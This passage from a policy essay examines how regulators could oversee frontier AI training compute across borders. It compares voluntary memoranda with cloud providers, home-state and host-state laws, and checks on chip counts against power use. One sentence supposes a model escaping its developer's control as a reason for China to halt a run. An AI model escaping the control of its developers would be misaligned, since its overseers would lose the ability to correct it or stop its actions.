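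A company that is willing to cooperate may not be free to do so. A Chinese provider that wanted to sign the memorandum would need the Chinese government's approval to share some of its records, and the auditors' case suggests that getting it could take many years and a serious threat. The problem would affect some countries much more than others. Richardson and colleagues found eight countries where every investment they could link to a US or Chinese operator had a Chinese operator, and 26 where every such investment had an American operator. Host governments in the first eight could demand information from the local data centre, but the operator might then have to break either local or Chinese law. The US government could create the same dilemma for American companies, as Britain learned when the White House asked developers to hold back their models.

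A developer with its own data centres, such as Meta, has no outside provider to confirm what it tells a regulator about its training runs. Heim and colleagues have similar doubts about close partners, such as Microsoft and OpenAI or Amazon and Anthropic, because both sides profit from rapid progress and have an incentive to collude in false reports. They recommend inspections, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for such companies. A regulator could also compare a developer's declared compute with its chip purchases and electricity use, if it could get those records from a source other than the developer.

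The hardest provider to influence might be one in Shanghai that uses Huawei chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security claims authority over many of these chips too, but American officials cannot cut off what one Chinese company supplies to another. China could inspect the data centre and stop a training run there at any time. A foreign regulator would have to persuade China that acting was in its own interest, for example because a model might escape its developer's control. If the same chips were in Johor, Malaysia could regulate them as it would regulate Nvidia's.

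### Speed, expertise and diplomacy

Supporters of voluntary arrangements can point out that legislation is slow. The EU proposed binding orders for electronic evidence in 2018 and could not use them until 2026. Regulators and providers could sign a memorandum within months and, if it worked badly, change it without going back to parliament. The ability to make such changes matters because training methods change quickly. For instance, a law that defined a frontier training run as work at a single site would soon have failed to cover some of the most capable models.

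Providers also understand their own systems much better than regulators do. Egan and Heim worry that a new regulator would struggle even to notice when a company was not complying. Engineers at a provider that has joined a scheme willingly may explain which measurements are reliable, which lawyers answering a formal demand may leave out if the demand doesn't ask for it. Some of the most useful technology is unfinished, and volunteers are probably the best way to test it, since it would be odd to require every data centre to install devices that nobody has shown to work.

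A memorandum might also cause fewer diplomatic disputes. The sixth government could ask the Singapore company for information without claiming authority over Singapore or Malaysia. If it passed a law with worldwide reach instead, the Singaporean and Malaysian governments might object to its reach even if they sympathised with its purpose.

Speed and flexibility are good reasons to start with a voluntary arrangement. They are weaker reasons to forgo formal powers, because they benefit only the regulators whose requests providers accept. The freedom that allows the parties to improve a memorandum also allows a provider to leave it when its most valuable customer complains.

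### What a law would add abroad and at home

A law would bind the providers that stayed out of a voluntary arrangement, so customers could no longer avoid questions by switching to them. It could also protect providers from being sued for breach of confidence, punish false reports and make a stop order apply to every provider in the country at once. The developer in the split-run example would then have to move abroad instead of renting from another domestic provider.

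However, formal powers are weaker abroad. The EU has much more power than the sixth government, but under DORA its inspectors can visit a foreign data centre only if the provider consents and the host state does not object. WilmerHale warns that even the US chip rule may go further than its statute allows.

Formal powers also have limits within the United States. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that if the US government compelled cloud companies to give it access to users' data, the courts might find this an unconstitutional search, particularly if the users had encrypted their information. A rule limited to billing totals and customer identities would be easier to defend in court than one that let officials read code. But it would also reveal less, so a US regulator might still need the developer's consent to find out what a model can do.

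The value of formal powers therefore depends on the government and the task. Singapore would gain a lot from a law requiring its companies to report training runs, but the sixth government would gain very little from an identical law unless Singapore or Malaysia agreed to help enforce it.

### Cooperation backed by home-state and host-state law

The most promising design keeps the memorandum for daily work and gives legal powers to the countries that can use them. It resembles the current oversight of Swift, in which Belgium's central bank holds formal powers and foreign central banks take part by agreement. Overseeing compute would usually require two such countries, because the company that owns the chips is often based in a different country from the data centre.

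The home state's law would require the provider to identify large customers, report their bookings and preserve records after an incident. It would also let the provider disclose this information to named foreign regulators without breaching its contracts, and let the lead overseer stop a run in an emergency. The host state's law would cover the building, allowing officials there to count chips, read electricity meters and enter the site if the figures did not match.

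In the Johor example, Singapore would receive the company's reports and Malaysia would check the hardware. Suppose the company reported that its Chinese customer was using 2,000 H100s when the true number was 6,500. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 2,000 would need at most 1.4 megawatts and all 6,500 up to about 4.6 megawatts, not counting other equipment and cooling. A discrepancy that large would give Malaysian officials a reason to inspect. They could miss it if the building was full of other customers' machines, so they would also want meter readings for each hall.

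Malaysia may already be moving in this direction. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Chip suppliers will produce some of the other records, because under the new US rule they are expected to document data centres' checks on their customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If the developer in the split-run example were Chinese, each provider's 6,500 chips would be more than eight times the amount that requires a licence. But the rule does not cover developers from most other countries, so it is only a partial substitute for a general reporting law.

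The largest gap in legal authority is in the United States, home to the biggest providers. In 2024 Heim and colleagues found that existing American statutes gave no firm basis for continuous oversight. The emergency law behind the proposed checks on foreign customers applied only to dealings with foreigners and required the president to maintain a declared national emergency. The Defense Production Act let the government demand information to assess American industry, but did not establish a permanent reporting system or a clear way to check compliance. Stopping a training run would require further authority. Without a new law, an American lead overseer would depend heavily on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

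Home and host states also need a reason to pass these laws. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" in which countries would have to oversee compute properly to receive the most advanced chips. They acknowledge that the club could damage the American chip industry and would become less effective if rivals caught up. It would also give the United States considerable influence over what counted as proper oversight. An international body could set the standard instead, but it would still need the chip-producing countries to enforce it.

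The combined design would handle some of the four refusals better than others. It would cover the small provider with no foreign sales and the developer with its own data centres, if they were in participating countries. It would also cover Chinese-made chips in Malaysia. It could not reach a provider in China unless Beijing took part. It also could not easily reach training done over the internet on computers contributed by thousands of volunteers, because there would be no single company to supervise, although Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralised system in 2025.

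Under the design, the sixth government would receive regular summaries from Singapore's regulator instead of writing to the Singapore company and getting no reply. It might learn that a developer had booked enough compute for a 10^26 FLOP run, receive the developer's name and ask Singapore or Malaysia to intervene before training began. Neither country would have to agree. If Singapore considered the run safe and Malaysia wanted the investment, the developer could finish its model despite the request.
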